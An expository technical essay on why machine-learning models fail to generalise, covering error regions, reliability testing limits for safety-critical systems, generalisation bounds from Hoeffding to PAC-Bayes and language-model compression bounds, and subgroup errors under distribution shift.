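# Mathematical tools for explaining where and why machine-learning models fail to generalise

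## What a generalisation error is and what would explain one

Machine learning is a way of writing programs by example. Nobody knows how to spell out, pixel by pixel, the rule for recognising a road sign or a collapsed lung. Engineers instead collect inputs with the right answers, and an algorithm adjusts a large formula until its outputs match those answers. The finished formula is a *model*, and the collection is its *training set*. Engineers hope the model will also give right answers on inputs outside the training set, an ability called *generalisation*.

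Let $x$ be an input, $f(x)$ the model's answer and $g(x)$ the required answer. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, describes $g$ as the true but usually unknown function. People know its value at the inputs they have labelled, but if they could write down the whole function, they would not need to learn it. The *input distribution* $P$ is how often different inputs occur. The *operational domain* is the stated range of conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as motorway driving in daylight. The idea comes from automated driving. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, proposes it for AI systems in general, arguing that a system without stated limits has too many possible uses for anyone to assess its risks.

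A *loss function* puts a number on each answer, and the simplest one gives 1 for wrong and 0 for right. The *generalisation error* is the expected loss on new inputs:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),g(x))\big]$$

With the 0–1 loss, this is the probability of a wrong answer, $\Pr[f(x)\neq g(x)]$. Statisticians also call it the *risk*, which here does not refer to harm. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, gives the example of a camera that looks for pedestrians. Missing a pedestrian can cause an injury, while detecting one who isn't there can cause needless sudden braking, but the 0–1 loss counts both errors equally.

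Nobody can compute $R(f)$ exactly, because $P$ and $g$ are both unknown. Engineers estimate it by holding back some labelled examples, the *test set*, and counting the model's mistakes on them. The *generalisation gap* is the generalisation error minus the error on the training data. A bad model can have a small gap. For example, a model that is wrong on 30% of its training data and 31% of new inputs has a gap of one percentage point but is useless for most purposes.

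### The error region

The inputs on which the model is wrong form its *error region*,

$$E=\{x : f(x)\neq g(x)\}$$

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) builds its definitions on this set. Under the 0–1 loss, the generalisation error is the set's probability, $R(f)=P(E)$. We can ask how probable the set is, where it lies and why it is there, but answering one of these questions rarely answers the others. For example, two models can each be wrong on 2% of photographs, one on unrelated pictures and the other on every picture taken in fog.

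*Identification of Failure Regions for Programs with Numeric Inputs* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) makes a similar distinction in testing ordinary software. It separates the *failure rate*, the share of possible inputs that fail, from the *failure pattern*, the shape those inputs form. The shape may be a block, a strip or isolated points. Earlier studies found that failing inputs tend to cluster, so a tester who has found one can search outwards from it for the edge of the region.

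Knowing the region of inputs where a model fails does not identify the cause. According to *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023), one fault in a program can produce many separate failure regions, and several faults can produce a single region. For learned models, *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) distinguishes the *triggering condition*, which is the kind of input that brings out the failure, from the insufficiency in the model that causes it. If a model fails in fog, for example, fog is the triggering condition and the cause is whatever in the model goes wrong in fog.

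### Why the same input always fails

Once training has stopped, a model of this kind is a fixed function. The same input produces the same answer every time, so an input in the error region fails today and will fail again tomorrow. (A chatbot that picks its words partly by lottery can answer differently on a second try, but the odds it draws from are fixed in the same way.)

Safety engineers call such failures *systematic*. Khlaaf cites the car-industry standard ISO 26262, under which a systematic failure has a definite cause that only a change to the design, documentation or the like can eliminate. An example of a *random* failure is stray radiation disrupting a chip that then works perfectly on the next run. Khlaaf objects that methods built to deal with worn-out or irradiated parts do not uncover design flaws.

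Researchers disagree about whether errors in learned models are purely systematic. Delseny and colleagues argue that these models show both systematic and random errors, because learning is a statistical process and a slightly different training set yields a different model. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) goes further and would count AI failures against the allowance that safety standards reserve for random failures.

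Much of this dispute goes away once we recognise that chance affects which examples are in the training set and which inputs arrive in use, but not what a finished model does with a given input. Failures in use can still have probabilities, because the inputs vary by chance. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that standards set no numerical failure targets for software because it fails systematically, but that engineers can estimate how likely a systematic fault is to become active in operation. They cannot, however, assume that failures are independent. Pai concedes this for a camera that reads signs from a taxiing aircraft, since successive frames show nearly the same scene. A second copy of the same model would not help as a backup, because it would fail on the same frames.

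### A worked example

Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the correct label is 0 below 0.50 and 1 from 0.50 upwards. The learner has to find the threshold. Its nearest training examples on either side are 0.49, labelled 0, and 0.55, labelled 1. It has no examples in between, so it puts its threshold midway, at 0.52.

The model gets every training example right, so its training error is zero. The error region is $[0.50, 0.52)$, where the model outputs 0 but the correct answer is 1. An input falls in this region with probability 2%, so the generalisation gap is also 2%. If the inputs in use were instead distributed uniformly between 0.45 and 0.55, the error region would stay the same, but the error rate would rise to 20%.

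The gap in the data causes the error. Adding one example at 0.51, with its correct label of 1, moves the midpoint to $(0.49+0.51)/2=0.50$ and leaves the error region empty.

*An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses the general form of this problem to show how much well-placed examples help. With $n$ examples drawn at random, the error shrinks roughly as $1/n$, so reaching an error of 0.001 takes on the order of 1,000 examples. A learner that chooses its own questions can halve the uncertain interval each time, so it needs about 10. A teacher who already knows the threshold, and therefore where the hole is, needs only two examples, one just to either side of the threshold. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same comparison between random examples and chosen questions.

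The same error region can have different causes. Suppose the training data had included an example at 0.515 mislabelled as 0 and another at 0.525 correctly labelled 1. The threshold would again be 0.52. Adding the example at 0.51 would then leave no threshold that fits all the labels, and the fix would be to correct the label at 0.515. Or suppose the data are plentiful but the device can store thresholds only in multiples of 0.04. The best available thresholds are then 0.48 and 0.52, each wrong on 2% of inputs, and no amount of data will change that.

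Delseny and colleagues give the standard names for part of this. *Estimation error* comes from having only a sample of the data, as with the hole between 0.49 and 0.55. *Approximation error* comes from using a family of formulas that does not contain the right one, as with the coarse device. *Optimisation error* comes from a training algorithm that does not reach the best formula available to it. Testing cannot show which error occurred here, because all three versions of the example give the same wrong answers at the same inputs.

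### Four tests of an explanation

An explanation of an error should show where the error occurs and identify a cause that, if changed, would remove the error. It should also predict errors that nobody has yet seen and guide a repair.

The "hole in the data" account lets even someone who does not know the true threshold work out that every error must lie between 0.49 and 0.55. Unlike the vaguer "too little data" account, it also identifies a cause we can test by changing it. "Too little data" is wrong because a thousand more examples above 0.60 would leave the threshold at 0.52.

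We can also use this account to predict that the model will fail on inputs such as 0.505 and 0.519 but not on 0.53. If we retrain it on a fresh sample whose points nearest the true boundary are 0.44 and 0.51, the threshold will land at 0.475 and the errors will move to the other side of the boundary, where the model will output 1 instead of 0.

Even when the cause of an error is correctly identified, an obvious repair can make the model worse. Here, collecting a correctly labelled example inside the hole, at 0.495, moves the midpoint to 0.5225 and raises the error rate to 2.25%. Whether an explanation can guide repair therefore needs to be tested separately from whether it identifies the cause.

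The example is also easier than real problems because it has one dimension and a known right answer. An image with a million pixels has no single "nearest pair" around a boundary. Marcu (2023) recounts a more realistic medical case in *Data Matters*. Rueckel and colleagues studied models that detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube into the chest, and nearly all the positive scans in the data came from patients who already had a tube. The team tested a model with good reported performance on new scans of patients who had the condition but no tube yet. The model detected the illness only where there were marks of a tube.

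That account identifies where the errors occur (in untreated patients) and gives a cause (nearly all the positive examples had tubes). It also led to a testable prediction that proved correct. It suggests training on positive scans without tubes, but this repair could fail even if the account is right, because the retrained model might rely on some other by-product of treatment. Only retraining would show whether it works.

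### Three neighbours of the generalisation error

An answer can look wrong without being a failure to generalise, and the usual categories of error overlap. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), for instance, lists generalisation, distributional and adversarial errors as separate types. Distributional errors occur when the data a model is used on differ from its training data.

*Label noise* means that the recorded answer is wrong. In a test set, it makes a correct prediction count as an error, even though the input lies outside the error region. Relabelling cannot remove another kind of noise. Two patients may have identical scans but different diagnoses, and then no function of the scan can be right about both. Delseny and colleagues use the standard term *Bayes risk* for the lowest error any predictor could reach, and better training can remove only the error above that level.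 The mislabelled example at 0.515 makes the model wrong on new inputs, so the result is a generalisation error caused by label noise, and anyone repairing the model needs to know both facts.

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong. Diochnos and colleagues found three definitions in use, which differ in what they compare the model's answer on the altered input with: the model's own answer on the original, the true answer for the original, or the true answer for the altered input. Suppose the model's threshold is 0.52 and an attacker moves an input from 0.495 to 0.505. The model's answer stays at 0, but the correct answer changes to 1, so this is a successful attack only under the third definition. If the attacker instead moves an input from 0.525 to 0.495, the model's answer changes correctly from 1 to 0, yet this is a successful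 attack under the first two definitions. Diochnos and colleagues favour the third, which requires the altered input to lie in the error region and which fits the vocabulary used here.

On that definition, an adversarial example is an input in the ordinary error region that someone deliberately searched for. Such examples are alarming because the error region can be so close to correctly classified inputs. In the threshold example, an attacker who can shift inputs by 0.01 raises the error rate from 2% to 4%. For inputs made of 10,000 random bits, Diochnos and colleagues calculate that changing about 117 bits is enough to raise any classifier's error rate from 1% to 50%. They acknowledge that this result covers evenly distributed bits and does not extend to photographs or speech.

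Whether failures on tampered inputs count towards the generalisation error depends on the operational domain. Pai would include abnormal inputs in the domain and count failures on them, and treats fragility as a sign of a badly defined domain. That seems right for glare or a dirty lens, but is less clear for an attacker, who has no fixed input distribution and will look for inputs the model gets wrong.

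A *wrong specification* means that the model does what $g$ requires, but $g$ is not what people need. Khlaaf stresses that a system can meet its specification and still do harm. One of Khlaaf's examples is a requirement that an automated car move into the correct lane before a turn. A car could satisfy this every time while forcing other drivers to brake hard, so a separate safety requirement is needed. Such a car has an empty error region with respect to the original $g$, and more training data of the same kind would not help.

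The difficult cases arise because most learned systems have no complete written $g$. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, treat the dataset as an implicit specification and warn that labelling errors can fall disproportionately on particular classes of input. For example, if annotators consistently leave people in wheelchairs out of the "pedestrian" category, a model that reproduces their rule will score perfectly on a test set they also labelled. If a written requirement states that wheelchair users are pedestrians, the labels are wrong and the model has an error region that testing against those labels cannot detect. If no such requirement exists, the fault is in the specification, and someone has to decide what $g$ should be before anyone can measure an error against it.

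## What tests and bounds say about the average error

Once people have settled what the right answers are, they can count how often a model gets them wrong. Suppose a model has answered $n$ test inputs without a mistake. If its true error rate is $p$ and each test input is an independent draw from the input distribution, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$. Statisticians usually reject any value of $p$ that would have given the clean run a chance below 5%. The largest value that survives satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so

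$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The *rule of three* gives $3/n$ as a 95% upper limit on the error rate after $n$ independent trials without a failure. The 95% means that, whatever the true rate is, the chance of a failure-free run long enough to put the limit below that rate is at most 5%.

An *inference* is one run of the model on one input. To show an error rate below $10^{-3}$ per inference, which some critics take to be about the best that learned models can reach, engineers need 3,000 inferences without an error. For $10^{-5}$ they need 300,000. A camera model running at ten frames a second processes that many in a little over eight hours, so computing time is no obstacle. But somebody has to know the right answer for every frame, and neighbouring frames are far from independent. A single failure also raises the upper limit on the error rate from $3/n$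 to about $4.7/n$, so the team must then run about 4,700 inferences in total to show $10^{-3}$.

For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual target is a catastrophic failure rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour. Under the same rule, showing that a system meets this target takes 3 billion hours of operation without such a failure, or about 340,000 years.

### Why testing runs out

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, thought the target of $10^{-9}$ failures per hour was reasonable. They calculated that this rate gives a fleet of 1,000 aircraft about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft carries many critical systems. They objected that nobody could show that a system met the target.

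In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA made a similar argument about ordinary software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their target was slightly different, a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ over a ten-hour mission, which means an average of $10^{10}$ hours between failures. One copy of the system would run for more than a million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies in parallel would still take 114 years, and they note that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. For a program that handles ten inputs a second, the target is equivalent to a failure probability of $2.78\times10^{-15}$ per input.

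Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar place from the Bayesian side, where the tester starts with a degree of belief about the failure rate and updates it. For a tester who starts with no opinion, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours after $t_0$ clean hours is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one. An even chance of $10^9$ failure-free hours therefore requires $10^9$ failure-free hours of testing first. A tester who starts out optimistic needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that optimism. In one example, the goal is a median time to failure of $10^6$ hours and the test lasts $10^3$ hours, so the tester essentially has to believe in the $10^6$ figure before the test begins.

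Engineers usually fix the faults they find in testing, but the returns diminish quickly. Littlewood and Strigini show this with failure data from a command and control system. After 40 failures and fixes, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130, it was 70 times. Testing finds common faults before rare ones, so each new fix takes more testing and improves reliability by less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit on how bad that fault might be, so engineers have to run the repaired program again to gain confidence in it. This applies strongly to neural networks, since retraining can change all of a network's weights at once.

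Redundancy looks like a way out. Butler and Finelli consider three separately written versions of a program that vote on each output, each failing once in a million executions. The system fails when two versions fail together. If the versions fail independently, the probability is about

$$3p^2=3\times10^{-12}$$

per execution, or roughly $10^{-8}$ per hour at one execution a second. Without independence, the hourly failure probability could be anything from zero to about $10^{-2}$. They cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence predicts. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason that carries over to learned models. Some inputs are harder than others, so the failure of one version is evidence that the input is hard and that the next version will fail on it too.

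It is also hard to test whether versions fail independently. Suppose two versions fail together once in $10^7$ hours, when they would do so only once in $10^{10}$ hours if their failures were independent. A century of testing has less than a one-in-ten chance of catching even one joint failure.

Recent railway work depends on the same assumption. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) analyse camera-only obstacle detection for driverless freight trains. Three subsystems, each with two channels, must agree, and the calculated hazard rate is below $10^{-7}$ per hour at speeds up to 120 km/h. The design requires the channels to be statistically independent, so this figure no longer holds if low sun dazzles every camera at once. Peleska and colleagues suggest adding other kinds of sensors, such as radar,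 to reduce the hazard rate further, which seems more promising than adding cameras.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at its most demanding safety level, but states in another part that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### A braking system with a modest target

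Many learned components have easier targets than $10^{-9}$. Pai works through one in detail: a camera system that warns the pilots of a taxiing aircraft when they approach a "No Entry" sign. The pilots are supposed to see the sign themselves and the system is a second line of defence, so a failure counts as minor. Minor failures may happen up to once in 1,000 flight hours. A safety analysis gives missed signs a share of that budget, $4\times10^{-4}$ per flight, and then halves it because an average flight meets two such signs. The target is therefore

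$$q=2\times10^{-4}$$

The network looks at each camera image and either detects the sign or misses it. A simple rule then collects the results from 12 images and confirms the sign if at least 6 of them are detections. The system fails when 7 or more of the 12 images are misses. If misses are independent and each has probability $p$, the failure probability is the binomial sum

$$\Pr(\text{sign missed})=\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}$$

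The sum equals $2\times10^{-4}$ when $p$ is about 0.124, so a network that misses one image in eight can be part of a system that misses one sign in 5,000. Pai requires a measured miss rate of at most 0.1 to leave a margin. At 0.1, the sum is about $5\times10^{-5}$.

All of the improvement comes from multiplying probabilities, which is valid only if the misses are independent, and Pai concedes that they are not. If the misses were completely dependent, so that the network detected a given sign in all 12 images or in none, voting would not help, and the system would miss 12.4% of signs, 620 times the target.

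Even partial dependence between errors can make the system miss its target. Suppose 1% of signs stand in a glare that makes the network miss every image, and on the other 99% it misses each image independently with probability 0.1. The average miss rate is then 0.109, which is below 0.124. But the system fails on every sign in the glare, so it misses just over 1% of signs, about 50 times the target. The average per-image miss rate alone cannot distinguish this network from one that meets the target.

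Pai defends the binomial model as a way to set requirements, which engineers must then verify on realistic, dependent data. One of those requirements is the original target for whole signs, and a system that passes it is acceptable however its errors cluster. Passing the per-image requirement alone does not ensure this. Checking the whole-sign requirement directly takes about 15,000 independent encounters with signs and no failures at 95% confidence, or 34,500 at 99.9%. Pai calculates that checking the per-image rate at roughly 99.9% confidence takes 26,393 independent images. If only one image per sign counts as independent, testing image by image requires only somewhat fewer encounters.

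### From one model to many

Pai's figure of 26,393 comes from *Hoeffding's inequality*, the starting point for most theory of generalisation. Take one fixed model and $n$ independent examples. The chance that its error on the examples falls short of its true error by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. (Pai also guards against a miss in the other direction, which doubles the probability.) With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, this gives

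$$\epsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.05)}{2\times10{,}000}}\approx0.012$$

A model with 3% errors on such a test set has a true error of at most 4.2%, with 95% confidence.

The calculation fails for training data, because the training algorithm picked the model for doing well on exactly those examples. If a million people each toss a coin 20 times, someone will probably get 20 heads, and it would be silly to conclude that this person's coin has two heads. The repair is to demand a limit that holds for every candidate at once. Let $H$ be the set of models that the algorithm could output, and $|H|$ their number. The chance that at least one of them breaks the limit is at most the sum of the separate chances, $|H|e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. Setting this to $\delta$, the allowed probability of being wrong, gives the *finite-class bound*. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every $h$ in $H$ satisfies

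$$R(h)\le \hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat R(h)$ is the error on the $n$ examples. For 10,000 examples and 95% confidence the last term is as follows.

| Candidate models | Limit on the gap |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.012 |
| 20 | 0.017 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.029 |
| All settings of ten million 32-bit weights | about 105 |

The second row matters in ordinary practice. A team that tries 20 models on one test set and keeps the best has used the test set for selection, so its bound is 0.017 instead of 0.012. The bound in the last row is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. Such bounds are called *vacuous*.

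A sharper version applies when the chosen model makes no mistakes on the examples. The square root disappears and the true error is at most

$$\frac{\ln|H|+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

With one candidate model and $\delta=0.05$, this limit is about $3/n$, so the rule of three is a generalisation bound for a single model. With a million candidates, the limit after 10,000 examples with no errors rises from 0.0003 to 0.0017.

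Real-valued weights make $H$ infinite, so theorists replace $\ln|H|$ with another measure of how flexible the class is. The *VC dimension* is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. *Rademacher complexity* measures how well the class can fit random labels on the examples at hand, and more recent proposals use measures from topology. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, give the common form of these bounds, in which the true error is at most the training error plus a term that depends on the class, the data and $\delta$. They proposed using such bounds in the hazard calculations that safety engineers already do for hardware. The idea is sensible, but they acknowledged that the best bounds for deep networks were still orders of magnitude above the measured errors.

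### The random-label experiment

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced the labels on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training photographs in ten categories, with random ones. Standard networks still learned every training label, but they got about 90% of new photographs wrong, no better than guessing. One of the same networks, trained on the true labels, got 11% to 14% of new photographs wrong, depending on the training aids used.

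Any bound that depends only on the class of networks, the number of examples and the training error has the same value in both runs, because all three are the same. The gap is 0.9 for the random labels, so a correct bound must be at least 0.9 for the true labels too. VC dimension therefore cannot explain why these networks generalise. Rademacher complexity cannot explain it either, because it measures the ability to fit random labels, which these networks have in full.

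One natural reply was that the class is too big. Training never finds most of the networks an architecture could represent, so perhaps the bound should cover only those it does find. Nagarajan and Kolter responded to this proposal in *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning* (2019). *Uniform convergence*, the strategy behind the finite-class bound, sets a single limit on the gap that holds for all the models in a set at once.

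Nagarajan and Kolter's clearest example has two classes of points, one on each of two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. A wide network trained on a sample learns to separate the spheres and makes few errors on new points. They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network got almost all of the moved points wrong, even though, by symmetry, they are as likely a sample as the original training set. A bound that covers all samples and all trained networks therefore has to allow for a gap of nearly 1 between a network's error on a sample and its average error.

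Their result covers uniform convergence applied directly to the trained network. It does not rule out bounds that apply uniform convergence to a simplified stand-in for the network, or bounds of other kinds. They also identify a region where the network makes errors, which is rare in this literature. The region consists of near-copies of the training points that lie on the wrong sphere, and they found it from their knowledge of the geometry, not from a bound.

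Other researchers set guarantees aside and looked for complexity measures that rise and fall with the generalisation gap. Kaindl and Kramer describe a large 2020 comparison by Jiang and colleagues, in which many measures based on the size of the weights failed to track it. Measures of *sharpness*, meaning how much the training error rises when the weights change slightly, did best. This may help an engineer choose between two models, but it does not put a limit on the error of either.

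### PAC-Bayes and information

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the count of models with a bet placed in advance. Before seeing the data, the theorist spreads a total probability of 1 over all possible models. This spread is the *prior*, $\pi$. Training then yields a second distribution $\rho$, the *posterior*, concentrated on models that fit. A standard form of the bound, for losses between 0 and 1, is

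$$\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}R(h)\le\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\rho}\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The term $\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\pi)$, the *relative entropy*, measures how far training has moved $\rho$ from the prior $\pi$. If the prior spreads evenly over a million models and training settles on one of them, the relative entropy is $\ln 1{,}000{,}000\approx13.8$, and the limit on the gap for 10,000 examples is 0.033, close to the finite-class figure. Putting more prior weight on that model lowers the limit, to 0.025 if the weight is 1%. The guarantee covers a model picked at random from $\rho$ for each prediction, and extending it to one fixed network takes further steps.

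In 2017 Dziugaite and Roy used this approach to compute the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more weights than training examples. On a simplified digit-recognition task, where test error was about 3%, most of their bounds fell between 16% and 22%. For a network trained on random labels, the bound was above 100%. The approach answers the random-label objection because the bound depends on the network that training produced, not only on the networks it could have produced.

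*How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel et al., 2025) shows that the best guarantee a PAC-Bayes bound can give depends only on how the prior, the initial weighting of the models, is distributed across error rates. The bound can reach a given target only if the prior puts enough weight on models that perform well.

Under the formula above, guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 from 10,000 examples requires a relative entropy of no more than about 42. The prior must then give the good models a share of at least $e^{-42}$, or roughly one part in $10^{18}$. Good networks may well be rarer than that among networks with random weights, so researchers commonly train the prior on part of the data. The resulting bound is still valid, but it covers only the last part of learning. It doesn't explain most of the good performance, which was already in the prior, and it is now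 more like a test on held-out data.

Information-theoretic bounds ask instead how much the finished model reveals about its training set. Let $S$ be the training set and $W$ the trained weights. Their *mutual information* $I(S;W)$ is zero if the weights would have been the same for any data, and large if someone could reconstruct the examples from the weights. For the 0–1 loss, the average gap over training sets is at most

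$$\sqrt{\frac{I(S;W)}{2n}}$$

If an algorithm picks one of a million models, $I(S;W)$ is at most $\ln 10^6 \approx 13.8$, which limits the average gap to 0.026 for 10,000 training examples. If the algorithm is deterministic and has real-valued weights, $I(S;W)$ can be infinite, in which case the formula gives no finite limit.

Perlaza and Zou (2024), in *The Method of Gaps*, note that many of these bounds are not guaranteed to be tight in a particular application. They instead derive exact equalities that express the average gap in terms of relative entropies. They intend these equalities to help explain the gap, not to make it easier to compute. Tighter bounds would still not identify the inputs a model gets wrong, because even an exact formula describes only an average over training sets, trained models and inputs.

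### Bounds for language models

Non-vacuous bounds, which for years covered small image classifiers, now also cover large language models, which predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text. These newer bounds rely on compressing the trained model. If the model can be described in $C$ bits, then $C\ln2$ can replace $\ln|H|$ in the finite-class bound, so a shorter description gives a smaller bound on the generalisation gap.

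*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) obtained such bounds by restricting training so that the changes to a model the size of GPT-2 would compress well. It treated each document as one example. A 2024 follow-up, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token as an example instead. Tokens in a text depend on each other, so the proof uses a *martingale* argument, which allows each token to depend on all those before it. Having more examples made the bounds non-vacuous for models as large as LLaMA2-70B, which has 70 billion weights.

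In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), Finzi and colleagues examined why larger models have smaller generalisation gaps. Their bound depends on the number of weights per training token, the variance of the loss, and the accuracy lost by storing the weights at lower precision. When developers use their computing power most efficiently, the first stays about constant as models grow and the other two shrink, so the bound tightens.

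These bounds are real advances, but they limit only the loss, which measures how well the model predicts text like its training text. A model can have a low loss and still produce false sentences if people often write them. The token-based bounds are narrower still, because they cover only a freshly drawn next token after each context in the training text. They don't cover a user's new question, which is a new context.

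### Three sources of error

A different piece of theory comes closer to naming a cause. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita, in *Informed Machine Learning*, set out the standard split of a model's error into the three parts that Delseny and colleagues name. Let $f^*$ be the best possible predictor, $h_a$ the best model in the class $H$, $h_e$ the model in $H$ with the lowest training error, and $h^*$ the model that the training algorithm actually returns. Then

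$$R(h^*)-R(f^*)=\underbrace{R(h_a)-R(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{R(h_e)-R(h_a)}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{R(h^*)-R(h_e)}_{\text{optimisation}}$$

The equation always holds because its middle terms cancel. In the earlier threshold example, the whole 2% is estimation error for the model with a gap in its data, and approximation error for the coarse device.

The parts of the error are hard to measure separately. According to Oneto and colleagues, theory can bound the estimation and optimisation errors, but nobody can usefully bound the approximation error without knowing the true distribution. A high training error suggests a problem other than estimation error. The model class could be too limited, the algorithm could have stopped too early, or the labels could be impossible to predict from the input. Reducing one part of the error can also increase another, since a larger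 class contains better models but makes them harder to identify with limited data.

Building in knowledge can ease that trade-off. Oneto and colleagues describe this as shrinking $H$ to the models that respect some known fact, which adds a fourth term for any good models the restriction excludes. In one of their examples, a model has to predict the motion of a damped spring beyond the range of its data. A model trained with a penalty for departing from the spring's equation did far better there than one trained on the data alone. The example is a toy, but it shows how an engineer can use the split to decide which stage of the process to change. The engineer can't use it to find which inputs the original model was getting wrong, because each term is again an average over all inputs.

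### Whether a bound explains

For a finished model, 10,000 held-out examples limit the gap to 0.012, and bounds computed from training data seldom come near that for a large network. The case for such bounds must therefore be that they explain something a test cannot. Andrew Gordon Wilson makes this case in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), arguing that a network can represent almost anything but tends towards simple solutions, and that bounds based on compression or PAC-Bayes capture this tendency. A high-degree polynomial with heavier penalties on its higher terms behaves the same way, fitting simple data smoothly while still being able to fit pure noise.

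This is a persuasive explanation of why the average error is low, because the trained model has a short description when the labels are true but not when they are random. It does not explain the errors that remain.

In the threshold example, suppose the learner can choose from 1,001 thresholds, spaced 0.001 apart from 0 to 1, and gets all 30 training examples right. The sharper finite-class bound limits its error to 33%. The true error is 2%, all of it between 0.50 and 0.52. Adding the example at 0.51 that repairs the model reduces the true error to zero and the bound to 32%. Adding an example at 0.90 instead lowers the bound by the same amount but leaves the true error at 2%, because the formula uses the number of examples and ignores their positions. The bound would also be the same for a model that was wrong between 0.48 and 0.50, or at points scattered along the line. A person with only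 the bound therefore cannot say where the errors lie, predict the next one or choose the example that would fix it.

A tight, valid bound on the average error can supply the number that a hazard calculation needs. But even an average error of zero can hide differences that matter. *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning* (Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for a large family of data distributions, some network classifies every training and validation example correctly and yet is unstable on nearly half of them, meaning that a tiny change to the input flips the answer. For 10,000 examples, the paper's formula gives a probability above 99.9% that at least 4,800 are unstable. Harmful changes are also common, since for inputs with $n$ dimensions, a small random change flips the answer on an unstable example with probability at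 least $1-2^{-n}$.

Another network with the same architecture also has zero error on the same data but is stable at every example. Its weights can be arbitrarily close to those of the unstable network. A training algorithm that uses only the error on examples, even with a preference for small weights, has no basis for choosing the stable network over the unstable one. Neither a test on more data of the same kind nor a bound built from their error counts would distinguish them.

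In the construction, many data points sit exactly on the unstable network's decision boundary. The network classifies these points correctly but misclassifies inputs a tiny distance to one side. Those nearby inputs have probability zero under the data distribution, so they add nothing to the generalisation error, even if a real sensor might produce many of them.

The theorem applies to distributions that Bastounis and colleagues constructed for it, and to networks that end in a hard yes-or-no threshold. It does not show that a network trained on photographs has this problem on half its data. As a possible remedy, they suggest training and testing on slightly altered copies of each example as well as the original, which would in principle tell the two networks apart. But this requires checking the whole neighbourhood of every point, and they warn that the computation can become overwhelming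 when inputs have many dimensions.

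## Groups of inputs on which a model fails, and changes in the data

An average error rate can combine groups of inputs that a model handles very differently. If we sort all inputs into groups that do not overlap, the generalisation error is each group's share times its own error rate, added up:

$$R(f)=\sum_g \pi_g\,e_g$$

Here $\pi_g$ is the probability that an input belongs to group $g$, and $e_g$ is the model's error rate on that group.

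Suppose a model looks for pedestrians in road photographs, and 2% of the photographs show fog. The model gets half of the foggy ones wrong and all the others right, so its error is $0.02\times0.5=1\%$. In winter, 20% of the photographs show fog. The same model still gets half of the foggy ones wrong and all the others right, but its error rises to $0.20\times0.5=10\%$.

A large test in summer would have correctly measured an error of about 1%. Dietterich (2025) points out in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* that learning theory gives guarantees only for inputs from the same distribution as the training data. If the model is used mostly on inputs that the training data cover poorly, its error can be arbitrarily large.

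The error rate within the group is more useful here than the average error rate. A test set of 10,000 summer photographs contains about 200 foggy ones, enough to estimate that the error rate in fog is between roughly 43% and 57%. With a forecast of how often winter will be foggy, one could then predict a winter error rate of 9% to 11%. But someone first has to think of fog and label the foggy photographs.

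### Searching for failing groups

*Slice discovery* is the automatic search for groups that nobody has labelled. *GH-ESD* (2025) defines an *error slice* in the usual way, as a group whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin. Many groups of photographs meet this definition but are not useful. For example, the 100 photographs that the model got wrong form a group with a 100% error rate. So the group also has to be coherent, meaning that a person can recognise what its members have in common.

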